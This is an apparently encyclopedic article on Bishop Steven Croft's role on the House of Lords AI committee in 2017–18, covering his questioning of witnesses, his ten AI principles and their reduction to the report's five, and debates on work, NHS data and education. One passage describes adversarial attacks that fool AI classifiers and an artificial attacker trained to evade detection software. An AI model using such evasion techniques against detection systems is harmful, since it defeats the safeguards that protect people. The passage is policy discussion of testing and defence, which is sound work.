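# Bishop Steven Croft on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2018

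## Croft's appointment and how the committee worked

Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, was the only serving bishop among the 13 members of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee of the upper house of the UK Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chaired the committee, which examined the economic, ethical and social implications of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017 and 2018. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out on 16 April 2018 and proposed, among other things, five ethical principles for AI. Croft questioned witnesses in public, wrote about AI during the inquiry, and discussed it in speeches for years afterwards.

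Croft sat in the House of Lords as one of the Lords Spiritual, the 26 Church of England bishops who hold seats by virtue of their office. Most members of the House are life peers, whom the monarch appoints on the prime minister's advice. Bishops attended the early parliaments of the Middle Ages as counsellors to the crown and great landholders, and they still have seats because the Church of England is the established church. The archbishops of Canterbury and York and the bishops of London, Durham and Winchester sit automatically. The other 21 places go mostly by length of service, though a 2015 Act temporarily gives women bishops priority. None of the bishops takes a party whip. Croft first sat as Bishop of Sheffield, from 15 July 2013 to 6 July 2016, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford*, and later returned to the House as Bishop of Oxford.

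### A committee for one session

A select committee is a small group of members who examine a subject by collecting written submissions and questioning witnesses, then publish recommendations. The government replies but need not follow them. Some committees are permanent, while others, which the Lords used to call "ad hoc" committees, examine one topic and disband after reporting. The House once appointed one ad hoc committee each session, but moved to four during the 2010–15 Parliament, including one to review how existing legislation was working (Lords of the Blog, 2017).

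Members propose the topics, and the Liaison Committee chooses among them. Its chair, Lord McFall, described the selection for 2017–18 to the House on 3 April 2017 (Hansard, the official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2017). Forty-five members had proposed topics, alone or jointly. The committee shortlisted nine and chose four: AI; citizenship; political polling and digital media; and a review of a 2006 Act on the countryside. It looked for subjects that would use members' expertise, complement the work of the Commons, cross departmental boundaries and fit into one session. AI did well against these criteria, and according to Parliament's website, as quoted by Premier Christian News, it fell outside the remit of every existing committee in either House.

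The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New investigative committees in the 2017–18 Session* (2017) recommended the AI committee on 21 March, and the House accepted the report on 3 April. Croft and his colleagues were not appointed until the end of June because the new committees belonged to the next session, which followed the general election on 8 June.

On 27 June 2017 the House of Lords agreed that a select committee on artificial intelligence was "desirable". On 29 June it passed a motion that named the 13 members and set a deadline of 31 March 2018 (Parallel Parliament, 2017). The names came from the Committee of Selection. The motion also gave the committee power to appoint specialist advisers, to send for "persons, papers and records" and to travel within the United Kingdom.

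Croft was a member of the committee from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Oxford*. The report's title page gives 13 March as the date it was ordered to be printed, so he served until the work was done. The report was published a month later.

### Why he said he joined

In *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017), Croft told the Church Times that he "wanted there to be a voice of the Church" in a debate about "what it means to be human". He argued that faith communities had a long tradition of thinking about that question. He was asking to be heard on philosophical grounds and claimed no technical knowledge. He also said that people had warmly welcomed his presence and readily saw an ethical side to the subject on which a bishop could be useful. His account is the only evidence of that welcome,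 and he gave it less than four weeks after his appointment, before the committee had heard any witnesses.

He named four subjects that he hoped to explore:

- the future of work, if AI destroyed millions of jobs
- control over personal data
- the use of AI to target and persuade people in politics
- remote warfare and autonomous weapons

A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for his diocese's website, Croft (2017) gave an everyday or topical example of each of these. A robot vacuum cleaner maps the living room, and its maker can sell the map to retailers who want to sell the owner cushion covers. Convoys of self-driving lorries were about to start trials on British roads. A chatbot had already helped 160,000 motorists to challenge parking fines without a lawyer. Sentry guns in South Korea could act autonomously, and 116 founders and leaders of robotics companies had just asked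 the United Nations to prevent an arms race. Croft wrote that science had asked religion hard questions in the 19th and 20th centuries, and that now "faith needs to ask hard questions once again of science".

The post is a better guide to Croft's concerns than to the evidence. On politics, he wrote that AI had shaped the last two American presidential elections and that the side with the better social media campaign won each time. His sources were a popular book about machine learning and a television documentary, neither of which could establish what decided an election. He added a fifth subject, superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, and reported that scientists thought the creation of intelligent life was "not far away". But at the committee's first public session, in October 2017, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said that general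 AI, with the full range of human abilities, was not in sight.

Wooldridge's view prevailed. *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee's report, cited his written evidence for the statement that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence. It used "AI" to mean narrow systems, which do particular tasks, unless otherwise stated. Its summary called the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This focus left plenty of room for Croft's first four subjects but very little for the fifth.

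### Evidence, visits and colleagues

The committee issued its call for written evidence on 19 July 2017, with a deadline of 6 September and a limit of six sides of A4. It received 223 submissions. Between October and December it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. The committee asked its witnesses and itself five broad questions: how AI affects people's everyday lives, what opportunities it offers the country, what risks it carries, how to engage the public responsibly, and what ethical issues it raises.

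Members also visited the AI company DeepMind in September. In November they went to Cambridge to see Microsoft's research laboratory, two start-ups and a university research centre, and a few days later they visited a BBC technology team. In December they joined a round table of companies at techUK, a trade association. A training firm, ASI Data Science, taught them how to program a neural network, the kind of software behind most of the recent progress in AI, which learns from examples. The National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private.

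This left the committee little spare time. The following summer, Lord Clement-Jones told a review of Lords committees that his own had been "rather breathless" in keeping up with events, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2018), a transcript that the speakers had not had the chance to correct.

Members had to declare their interests when they first spoke in public. At the first session everyone forgot, including the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, until someone reminded him partway through. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records the declarations that followed. Lord Levene chaired the British arm of the defence company General Dynamics, and Lord Swinfen ran a charity that gave specialist medical advice by email. Croft declared that he was treasurer of the All-Party Parliamentary Group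 on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in the subject. He also declared that his eldest son, Paul Croft, was co-founder and creative director of a cluster of games development companies, the largest of which was Mediatonic. Clement-Jones co-chaired the all-party group, so he and Croft had a connection outside the committee, though neither declaration shows that it played any part in Croft's appointment.

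Lords committees' habit of seeking consensus makes any single member's influence hard to trace. Chapman (2017), in *Lessons from the House of Lords Select Committee on Charities*, described the inquiry she had just advised, which followed much the same calendar as the AI committee's, a year earlier. Its members sought consensus even when that meant compromise, and she had heard that this was common. They agreed an outline around the new year and then worked through the chairman's drafts. If the AI committee worked the same way, its report is a poor source for Croft's own opinions, and the transcripts of oral evidence matter more.

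### Whose questions were they?

In the transcripts, each main question has a number, such as Q6 or Q147, and the name of the member who asked it. Follow-ups usually have no number. The numbered questions under Croft's name may not be a reliable list of his concerns.

Members did not usually write the questions they asked. House of Lords (2018), a guide for witnesses that officials updated a month after the AI committee's report came out, describes the normal procedure. Committee staff draft a list of questions, and the clerk, who heads the staff, normally sends it to witnesses in the week before they appear so that they can prepare. Members may leave out some questions, change the order or add their own. Chapman also counted supplying possible questions among her duties as an adviser.

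The AI committee's sessions fit this description. On 17 October the chairman began his first substantive question by remarking that the witnesses had "seen the way they develop". At the first session Lord Giddens, a sociologist, said he would skip the question "on here" because others had more or less covered it, and asked one of his own. The chairman, short of time, said he would get Lord St John "to ask his question" and then Lord Giddens to ask his. Members evidently arrived with questions already assigned. The guide has no rule for sharing out the list of questions, and the chairman, who called on members by name, is the most likely person to have done it.

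A numbered question is therefore weak evidence of what the member asking it cared about, because it may just have been that member's turn. A follow-up question is better evidence, since the member has to think of it on the spot, and so is a personal remark that a clerk would not have drafted.

On 28 November 2017 the committee took evidence on the misuse of AI and on cybersecurity from Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and Mark Briers, who ran the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. In Q147 Croft asked about adversarial AI, "which I gather is researchers attempting to fool AI systems" into wrong classifications or decisions. The "I gather" sounds as if he was reading from a brief. (A typical trick is to alter an image so slightly that a person sees no change but the software misclassifies it.) He asked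 how far recent developments in the field were a problem for the wider use of AI, and whether the witnesses expected stress-testing to become compulsory.

Hankin replied that his own team had had considerable success in training an artificial attacker to evade its best detection software, and concluded that defenders should not rely on AI alone. He cited Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and said that anyone standing near the machines could have heard that something was wrong, whatever the network monitors showed. Briers compared stress-testing to the work of penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and find weak points, and predicted a market for people who would do the same to AI systems. Neither man said whether testing should be compulsory.

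Croft did not press them on it but asked whether the people doing this would typically have doctorates or be "very bright teenagers who are going rogue", as in science fiction films. Briers thought they would have doctorates or better for now, but that simpler, freely available tools would eventually open the field to teenagers.

The first half of the exchange reveals almost nothing about Croft. Compulsory testing was the only point of policy in his question, and he did not press it when it went unanswered. The summary of the 2018 report does not call for it either. The second half is more his own, since it turns from the technique to the kind of person who would use it, a natural concern for a bishop. But his question about teenagers was a livelier version of a worry Lord Giddens had raised two questions earlier, when he asked whether AI-enabled attacks would spread from governments to everyone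 else.

Croft's attendance is another reason for caution. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) for 17 October, a session on robot ethics and technical standards, lists ten members present, and Croft is not among them. The witnesses were Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the standards body of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Baroness Bakewell asked who should answer for the ethics of AI, and Winfield said that every AI engineer needed training in the subject. Karachalios told the committee that human intelligence might have a source deeper than computation, one that people call "the soul, or the spirit", and he regretted that scientists did not discuss it. Croft had told the Church Times that he was joining the committee to have a very similar debate.

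## Ethics: from his first question to the report's five principles

Croft told witnesses on 24 October 2017 that ethics "runs as a thread through all our questions" (UK Parliament, *Dr David Barber, Digital Catapult and NVIDIA*). He had begun asking about ethics two weeks earlier with Q6, his first question to any witness.

At the committee's opening session on 10 October, Croft asked three academics how best to deal with the ethical issues that AI raised. He asked whether the government should regulate AI, now or within ten years, and to what end, or whether a voluntary approach led by industry or changes to corporate governance would work better. This list of options reads as if a clerk drafted it. He also asked whether universities taught ethics to computer scientists, because he thought the country was still suffering from "a generation of bankers not learning ethics", a remark that sounds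 like his own.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was finishing a review of the AI industry for the government, answered the part about universities. She was a former president of the British Computer Society, which requires every degree it accredits to include ethics. "That is really reassuring", Croft said. Hall thought most British computing degrees were accredited, though she was not sure about Oxford's. Michael Wooldridge, who taught there, said Oxford's was not.

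Wooldridge was still confident that almost every computer science student in the country got some training in ethics. He said that his own students worked through case studies and that the professional codes, one of which he summed up as "Don't do bad things when you write computer programs", already covered most of the issues. The point of the comparison with bankers was whether such teaching changes what graduates do at work, and neither Wooldridge nor Hall offered any evidence that it does.

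### A law, a code or neither?

Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and was also "not convinced that AI-specific ethical guidelines are particularly necessary". He preferred to look at particular fields, such as healthcare and data protection. Insurers' interest in data from fitness trackers made him "slightly squeamish". He repeated the argument in an article for his department, *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, where he warned against "knee-jerk legislation" and suggested asking whether health, insurance and finance each needed their own rules.

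The third witness, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, agreed with Wooldridge about the law but also wanted a long-term commitment that advanced AI would benefit all of humanity, not one company or one country. He said it might not be too early to set out how AI could serve the common good and to "begin to bake in that commitment". Viscount Ridley then read out a similar proposal from the written evidence of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Ridley asked whether Britain could gain an advantage by settling the ethics early, as it had with reproductive technology after the Warnock report of the 1980s. Bostrom doubted that anyone could work out all the ethics of AI in advance, but he thought Britain could still "occupy the moral high ground".

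Croft was absent on 17 October, when three lawyers argued about regulation at greater length. Chris Reed of Queen Mary University of London thought the biggest danger was regulating too early. He wanted regulation to match the risk, as it does when the state regulates financial markets heavily and eBay lightly. Jeremy Barnett, a barrister, wanted a regulator with real powers and a "kill switch" for algorithms that keep learning after their owner has disappeared. Karen Yeung of King's College London pointed out that some law already applied, but she thought the government had a responsibility to fill a vacuum around social networks and fake news.

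The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a position close to Reed's. In its summary, it called AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and left the job to existing regulators, provided they had enough money and power. It followed only half of Wooldridge's advice, though, because it also proposed ethical principles specifically for AI. The principles were meant to give clarity in the short term and could form the basis for regulation later if it proved necessary.

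### Pressing companies and regulators

On 24 October, Croft asked about what companies did in practice (Q43). NVIDIA, which makes the processors that much AI software runs on, had skipped the section on ethics in its written submission, citing lack of space. Croft said several members were curious about this. Timothy Lanfear, speaking for the company, said it had a code of ethics but placed no restrictions on who could use its technology. "I confess I am struggling a little", he added, since ethics was not his core thinking as a technologist. Croft asked whether the code was public and how staff learned it. Lanfear described a compulsory course for new employees, but when Croft asked again whether the code was public, he did not know.

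The exchange was polite but damaging. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a code they cannot read, and a voluntary approach was one of the main alternatives to law raised in Q6. Marko Balabanovic of Digital Catapult, an innovation centre, told the same session that he did not think the process could be entirely voluntary.

A week later Croft was less patient. Lord Giddens had asked how to stop large corporations from monopolising data. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, called this "a vexing problem" that data protection law could not solve alone, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said it was a matter for competition law. Croft said he did not yet get "a real sense of urgency" from them. He had not heard anyone call the situation dreadful, or say that it needed fixing for "the health of the world and the common good".

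Denham replied that since May she had been investigating the use of voters' data in the Brexit referendum and other campaigns. She also objected that the members were conflating small firms' lack of access to data with the big platforms' hidden influence on people's lives. She had a point, because giving start-ups more data would not make political advertising on Facebook easier to inspect. At the end of the session, Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster returned to Croft's challenge and agreed that there was some urgency, as five big companies held the useful datasets.

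In Q67, that same afternoon, Croft asked three campaigners and technologists whether Hall's review, by then public, went far enough. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group thought it concentrated on growing the industry and paid too little attention to cases where nobody should use AI. Olivier Thereaux of the Open Data Institute was unsure that the review's main proposal for sharing data, a set of agreements called data trusts, would be enough. "If not data trusts, then what?" Croft asked. Thereaux described seven drug companies that had agreed to share data on antimicrobial resistance because the threat gave them a strong reason to co-operate. Without such an incentive, he suggested, a mechanism for sharing would not achieve much.

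### Why not let a machine kill?

Croft asked his most philosophical question at the session on military AI on 28 November. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, had told the committee that Britain's definition of such weapons was far narrower than other countries'. The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it was aware and showed intention, so ministers could safely promise never to use one. Croft said he was concerned that the UK was "so out of step with other nations". He then pointed out that the witnesses had drawn many distinctions between degrees of autonomy without explaining why autonomy mattered morally. He asked for the ethical basis of their positions, but the chairman postponed the question.

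In Q159, Croft asked whether the UK should support an international ban on fully or semi-autonomous weapons, and whether one was feasible. Mike Stone, a former chief information officer at the Ministry of Defence, said no. Major Kitty McKendrick, a serving officer, would not recommend a policy but stressed existing humanitarian law and the legal review of new weapons. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales thought a ban misguided because nobody could verify it. He said he could tell with certainty whether a weapon contained a laser but had no comparable test for AI.

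Only Sharkey addressed the moral question. He said that some American generals and the German government thought it beneath human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone. When the chairman eventually offered Croft his postponed question, Croft replied that the witnesses had answered it and thanked them for explaining the international law. But the law does not settle the moral question, because a machine might in principle spare civilians and use proportionate force, as the laws of war require, and Sharkey's argument from dignity would still apply to it.

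### Public trust and the fertility regulator

On 12 December two ministers appeared before the committee, Matt Hancock from the digital department and Lord Henley from the business department. After another member asked how the government's new AI bodies would fit together (Q191), Croft said the inquiry had exposed the danger of a gap between what AI could already do and what the public understood and trusted. He asked how the new bodies would provide the leadership and communication to close it.

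Hancock said that this gap was the reason for the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). He compared the centre with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had led on the ethics and the public argument as well as the practicalities when fertility treatment and stem-cell research promised great benefits and raised profound ethical questions. The new centre would likewise have technical experts who knew what was possible and "ethicists who understand what should be done".

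In Q196, Croft returned to the subject of the centre and asked about its role in regulation and its timetable. Hancock's answer began to weaken the comparison with the fertility authority, which licenses clinics and can stop them working. He said that the CDEI would not be a regulator. It would recommend changes, which made it more like the National Infrastructure Commission, an advisory body. Later in the session, Ridley added that fertility treatment is one industry, whereas AI, like electricity, is used in all of them, and Hancock agreed. Hancock did not explain why the British public would trust an adviser without legal powers as much as it had trusted a fertility regulator that had them.

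Croft's last question to the ministers was whether the centre's remit would extend to combining ethics with computing in schools. Hancock passed that to the Department for Education because he did not want the new body to start by trying to "boil the ocean". The committee took up the issue in its report, recommending that the ethical design and use of technology become an integral part of the curriculum. Croft had raised the same idea for undergraduates in Q6.

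### Ten commandments and five principles

In January 2018 the committee was "just beginning the process of distilling" its evidence, according to Croft's (2018) Church Times article *Artificial intelligence can do immense good*. On 27 February he presented ten principles of his own at a Westminster eForum seminar on AI and robotics. The date is from the website Internet of Business, quoted in Currier's (2018) *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing*. The website reported that Croft had called the principles "the Ten Commandments of AI", and the religious press took up the phrase. According to The Christian Post's *10 Commandments of Artificial Intelligence*, he came up with the list after a debate on trust, ethics and cybersecurity.

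Two weeks after the seminar, the committee ordered its report to be printed. The table compares Croft's list, as Christian Today printed it, with the committee's five principles, from UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*. Words in quotation marks are exact.

| Croft, February 2018 | The committee, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. "AI should be designed for all, and benefit humanity." | 1. AI should be developed "for the common good and benefit of humanity". |
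| 2. "AI should operate on principles of transparency and fairness, and be well signposted." | 2. "Artificial intelligence should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness." |
| 3. AI must not "transgress the data rights and privacy of individuals, families, or communities". | 3. AI must not "diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities". |
| 4. "The application of AI should be to reduce inequality of wealth, health, and opportunity." | Dropped |
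| 5. No criminal use, and no subverting "the values of our democracy, nor truth, nor courtesy in public discourse". | Dropped |
| 6. AI should mainly "enhance and augment, rather than replace, human labour and creativity". | Dropped |
| 7. In "a digital and artificially intelligent world", citizens have a right "to be adequately educated to flourish mentally, emotionally, and economically". | 4. Alongside AI, citizens should have a right "to be educated to enable them to flourish mentally, emotionally and economically". |
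| 8. No development or deployment "separately from consideration of the ethical consequences of its applications". | Dropped |
| 9. "The autonomous power to hurt or destroy should never be vested in artificial intelligence." | 5. AI must never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". |
| 10. Governments should steer the best AI research and use "toward the most urgent problems facing humanity". | Dropped |

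The committee kept five of Croft's ten principles, in his order, and cut the rest. Phrases as specific as "individuals, families or communities" and "mentally, emotionally and economically" remained almost unchanged, and two people are unlikely to have come up with them independently.

Some of the small changes matter. "Intelligibility" replaced "transparency", which the evidence supported. Thereaux had told the committee that publishing the inner numbers of a neural network reveals nothing about what it does or why, so a system can be transparent and still make no sense to anyone. The code dropped the request for good signposting, but the report asked industry to set up a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI makes significant or sensitive decisions about them. "Common good" was Bostrom's phrase, though Croft had also used it when he complained about the lack of urgency. It is the vaguest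 term in the code, and Wachter had warned the committee that there was no agreed definition of the public good.

The education principle in UK Parliament's press notice has "should have the right", but Gizmodo Australia printed "have the right", which was Croft's wording.

The ban on autonomous power changed most between Croft's published list and the report, which added "deceive" to "hurt" and "destroy". Nothing shows who added the word, but it may be a remnant of Croft's fifth commandment, which protected truth in public life. The idea had also come up on 17 October, at a session he missed, when Baroness Grender picked out a remark by the robot ethicist Alan Winfield about the "potential to deceive".

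The committee also added "human beings", which narrows the rule. Stone had described a defensive missile system on the Navy's Type 45 destroyers that has to react faster than any person could. Read literally, Croft's version forbids this system because it has the autonomous power to destroy, while the committee's version permits it as long as it shoots only at missiles.

### Who wrote them?

In a Lords debate on AI's impact on human relationships and society on 5 June 2026 (listed in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords*, 2026), Lord Clement-Jones said that Croft "proposed the ethical framework of five principles" in the 2018 report. He added that the principles had since appeared, "in substance", in those of the OECD, the G20 and a series of international declarations. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI* reproduces the speech.

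Clement-Jones was in a good position to know who had proposed what, but he was also complimenting a colleague eight years after the event. The 2018 documents credit the whole committee. Its summary reads "We propose five principles", and on the day of publication Croft (2018) wrote in a blog post, *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, that the committee had shaped them. In a later speech to the Lords, published by the Diocese of Oxford, he presented the code as a response to "multiple requests from across the sector".

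Croft published his ten principles while the committee was drafting, so he could have taken five from a draft and added five of his own. But he described the reverse in May 2022. Speaking in the Moses Room, which has a painting of Moses bringing down the tablets of the law, he joked that there were "originally 10 commandments" but the committee had "wisely whittled" them down (*AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2022). His account fits the table exactly. Croft most likely proposed ten principles, and his colleagues chose five and edited them, so Clement-Jones's version is mostly right but slightly oversimplified.

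### Did they travel?

His claim about influence is much harder to support. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a set drawn from them a month later. Both came after the committee's report, and much of the content overlaps. The OECD's text covers benefit to people and the planet, fairness, privacy and transparency, and it advises governments to prepare their citizens for AI through education and training. It has nothing as blunt as the committee's ban on the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive. It also includes safety and accountability, which the committee's five principles leave out.

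The resemblance is weak evidence of influence because many people were writing similar lists. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up in January 2017, before the committee existed, called for shared benefit, privacy and the avoidance of an arms race in autonomous weapons. The OECD's drafters could have written nearly all of their text without reading the Lords report. Clement-Jones named no meeting, draft or person that connected the two.

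The British government, the report's main audience, eventually wrote a different list. A later parliamentary report, *Governance of AI*, gives the five principles from the government's white paper of March 2023: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Fairness is on both lists, and explainability is close to intelligibility. The common good, the right to education and the ban on autonomous harm are missing from the government's list. The government did rely on existing regulators to apply its principles, as the committee had recommended in 2018. On this evidence, the committee's advice about who should regulate AI lasted better in Britain than the wording that began with Croft.

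## Inequality, work and education: his questions and the answers

The committee dropped Croft's principle that AI should reduce inequality, but one of the most personal questions he asked was about inequality. He asked it on 14 November 2017, at a session on the future of work. UK Parliament's transcript lists three witnesses: Olly Buston, who ran the think tank Future Advocacy; Dame Henrietta Moore, director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London; and Richard Susskind, who had written about the future of the professions and advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology.

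### Forecasts by constituency

Buston said that a month earlier Future Advocacy had estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, which ranged from 20 to 40 per cent across parliamentary constituencies. He said much of this research built on a study by two Oxford academics, Frey and Osborne, who assumed that machines would most easily take over repetitive work in predictable surroundings. Later studies by the OECD and the accountancy firms looked at separate tasks within a job. Buston also cited the consultancy McKinsey, which thought existing technology could do more than 30 per cent of the tasks in 60 per cent of occupations.

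These are estimates of what machines could do. They don't cover whether employers will buy the machines or how many new jobs will be created. Buston admitted there was much less agreement about the number of new jobs, and accepted that figures for a single constituency were less accurate because the samples were smaller. Moore called the predictions "evidence light" but wanted to work with them for lack of anything better.

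Susskind thought many of the forecasts were "entirely unreliable" because forecasters ask how a machine could copy what people do now, when technology often gets the same result in another way. He said that in 50 years people would find it unbelievable that surgeons used to cut bodies open, because treatment would be non-invasive rather than done by robots with scalpels.

Viscount Ridley doubted that automation would reduce employment. He said there had been "bloodcurdling warnings" about it since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that computers in factories would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", and a commission gave President Johnson much the same warning in 1964. Ridley said automation had nevertheless increased employment throughout, and asked why this time should be different.

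Susskind replied that machines would take the new jobs as well. When machines took over physical work in the past, people moved into mental work, but he had found no sign that people would keep an advantage in the jobs now emerging. He was talking about the long run; for the 2020s he expected "redeployment rather than unemployment". Buston argued that the inequalities of the Industrial Revolution had helped to produce fascism and communism before societies learned to share the wealth. Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century, and Buston conceded that he might have given "quite a weak answer".

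Ridley made the stronger case about the total number of jobs, because he could cite two centuries of experience while Susskind was relying on a prediction about machines that nobody had yet built. But Croft was worried about individual towns, and a town that has lost its steelworks can stay poor even while national employment rises.

### Yorkshire and the robots

In Q98, Croft said that the unequal spread of the change was the "most chilling and disturbing" scenario he had heard about AI. He admired the witnesses' optimism but could not share it on the evidence they had given. He had lived mostly in Yorkshire, among people whose towns had lost their pits and steelworks, and he said that such places were "clearly" the ones the disruption would hit hardest. He thought the disruption was inevitable, because nobody could avoid the competitive gains in productivity that would drive it, and he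 asked what the country needed to do now to prepare.

Croft wrote the part about Yorkshire himself. He may have written the rest too, because it overlapped with a question Lord Giddens still had to ask, on whether the government should already be planning for the effect on jobs. Giddens grumbled that the witnesses had answered his questions roughly five times. The Bishop of Durham, Paul Butler, shared Croft's worry. The Church Times reported that Butler had told Parliament in June that the government's industrial strategy must address the threat from automation to livelihoods in the north-east.

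"Clearly" was too strong, though. Buston had said that many of the most exposed constituencies were in the north and the Midlands, but the first on his list was Hayes and Harlington, in west London, where Heathrow airport supports many warehousing and driving jobs. A place beside a major airport can probably replace lost jobs more easily than a former pit village, but Buston's figures covered only exposure, not recovery.

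Moore, who answered first, said that governments call spending on infrastructure an investment and spending on social care a cost, and that they should start by treating both as investment. Many parts of the country, she said, already suffered "extreme immiseration" after years of neglect. She wanted a new social contract on who shares in the wealth that machines create, and asked, "Who owns the robots?" She suggested that people who neither design the machines nor profit from them directly might receive a dividend, perhaps through a local scheme or a national wealth fund.

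Buston thought the old economic model was breaking down. Capital used to supply the infrastructure while labour did the work, but in future capital would do the work as well. This was a problem for a state that relied heavily on income tax, which also discouraged employers from hiring. He did not take Bill Gates's proposal for a robot tax literally, since most of the "robots" would be software. He saw potential in a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, but noted that it would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

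Susskind told Croft he did not share his pessimism "on one dimension". He thought technology could make medical, legal and educational help available to everyone at once, without the professionals who now act as gatekeepers. He was gloomier about ownership than the other two. He expected most of the value to end up with the few people and organisations that held the data, software and hardware, and said that a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" did not begin to address this.

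These were serious answers about ownership and tax, but they would not have helped a council leader in Rotherham decide what to do. Buston came closest to practical advice a few minutes later, when he replied to Giddens by proposing regional strategies that combined investment with financial and psychological support for people who lost their jobs. His example was call centres, which employed about a million people, many of them in former industrial heartlands. He said competition could quickly eliminate many of those jobs once the software was good enough. This example supported Croft's case better than anything in the reply to Q98, but Croft asked no more questions that afternoon.

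When Giddens raised jobs with the ministers on 12 December, they also said little about regional differences. Matt Hancock said that the jobs automation could replace "will go", and that the government should support the people affected and help to create new work. Lord Henley cited an industry review's prediction of a net gain in manufacturing jobs from digital technology. In its 2018 report, the committee asked the government to explain how it would tackle any social or regional inequality that AI caused. The recommendations reflected Croft's concern but did not include his principle.

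### Who gains from patients' records?

Ownership came up again on 21 November, when the committee discussed health. Companies wanted NHS records to train AI, and Baroness Grender asked how the taxpayers who had paid for the health service would get some of the value back. Nicola Perrin, who led a project on patient data at the Wellcome Trust, said there was no clear business model yet. Julian Huppert, who chaired an independent panel reviewing DeepMind's health work, said the Royal Free hospital trust in London had five years' free use of an app that warned of kidney injury, in exchange for feedback to DeepMind from the doctors and nurses.

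Croft interrupted to check his understanding. It sounded to him like a market in which NHS trusts each made different deals with different companies, over data that varied greatly in value. He said this was "a much more chaotic picture" than he had assumed, and not one that commanded public confidence. Perrin called this "an extremely good summary" and Huppert found it "worryingly accurate". The follow-up was effective because Croft had pieced together the overall picture from scattered remarks and got the experts to confirm it.

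He raised the point again in the second session that afternoon, asking whether NHS data was really "somewhat chaotic and massively unready", with staff still sending faxes (Q131). Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who had worked for AI companies, said it was. He had devised a scale that ran from D, for data of unknown quality that researchers struggle to reach, up to A, for data ready for machine learning. He said that moving data even from D to C was hugely expensive. He also gave a rough estimate of the records' value, based on IBM's $1 billion purchase of an American company that he thought covered five or six million patients. The NHS had about ten times as many. Individual trusts were therefore negotiating over parts of an asset that might be worth billions but was barely usable in its current form.

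Croft's other numbered questions that day, Q123 and Q140, reveal less about him. In both, he asked whether AI in healthcare needed new ethical standards or the existing codes were enough. The wording was nearly the same, which suggests that staff may have drafted them. Huppert thought the existing principles still applied but needed much more work in practice. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, said the NHS arguably had a "plethora" of ethics bodies already.

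### Too few teachers, or too few pupils?

In Q183, on 12 December, Croft cited a Royal Society report from the month before. The report found a shortage of highly qualified computing teachers and poor availability of the computing GCSE, an exam pupils take at 16. He asked whether the government's new measures were enough, and whether its planned national centre for computing was a step in the right direction.

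Rosemary Luckin, who specialised in the use of AI in education, wanted to separate computing from AI. She expected AI to change teachers' jobs more than anyone else's, because they would have to teach different things in different ways. Croft checked that she meant all teachers, not just those in computer science, and she confirmed that she did. She said everyone needed to understand enough about AI to judge whether they were happy for a system to make a decision about them.

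Croft then asked what "we" should be doing to equip all teachers for the change. Luckin replied, "As far as I can see, nothing, and that is really worrying", evidently referring to what anyone was already doing. Croft had found a gap that the government's measures for computing teachers would not fill, but he got no proposal for filling it.

Miles Berry, who trained computing teachers at the University of Roehampton, said that only about 30 per cent of secondary computing teachers had an academic background in the subject. The government had promised £84 million, which he worked out at about £10,500 for each teacher who needed to qualify, enough for the fees on a master's course. That implies about 8,000 teachers. He also said that close to 70 per cent of pupils in their GCSE year were at schools that offered computing, but only 11 per cent of those pupils chose it.

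That last figure does not fit well with how Croft framed his question, since a shortage of teachers cannot be the only reason pupils turn down a course their school already runs. Berry partly blamed the exam, which catered for the most academic pupils, was at least as hard as physics, and attracted only one girl for every four boys. He wanted a broader qualification that also covered how computing affects individuals and society.

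Five years earlier, Berry and other advisers had drafted a version of the curriculum that taught children about the social and ethical effects of technology, but ministers had much of it removed to make room for topics such as binary arithmetic. Croft referred to this session later the same afternoon, when he asked Hancock about combining ethics with computing in schools.

### Suspicion and flourishing

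At the final public session, on 19 December, three academics discussed how people talk about AI. They spent much of the session on teaching children to question what they read and to protect their data. In Q221 Croft asked what ethical framework would build "a flourishing society" as well as public trust. He told the witnesses they had been good on "a strong hermeneutic of suspicion", a scholar's phrase for reading that looks for hidden motives, but had said little about how to identify what is good.

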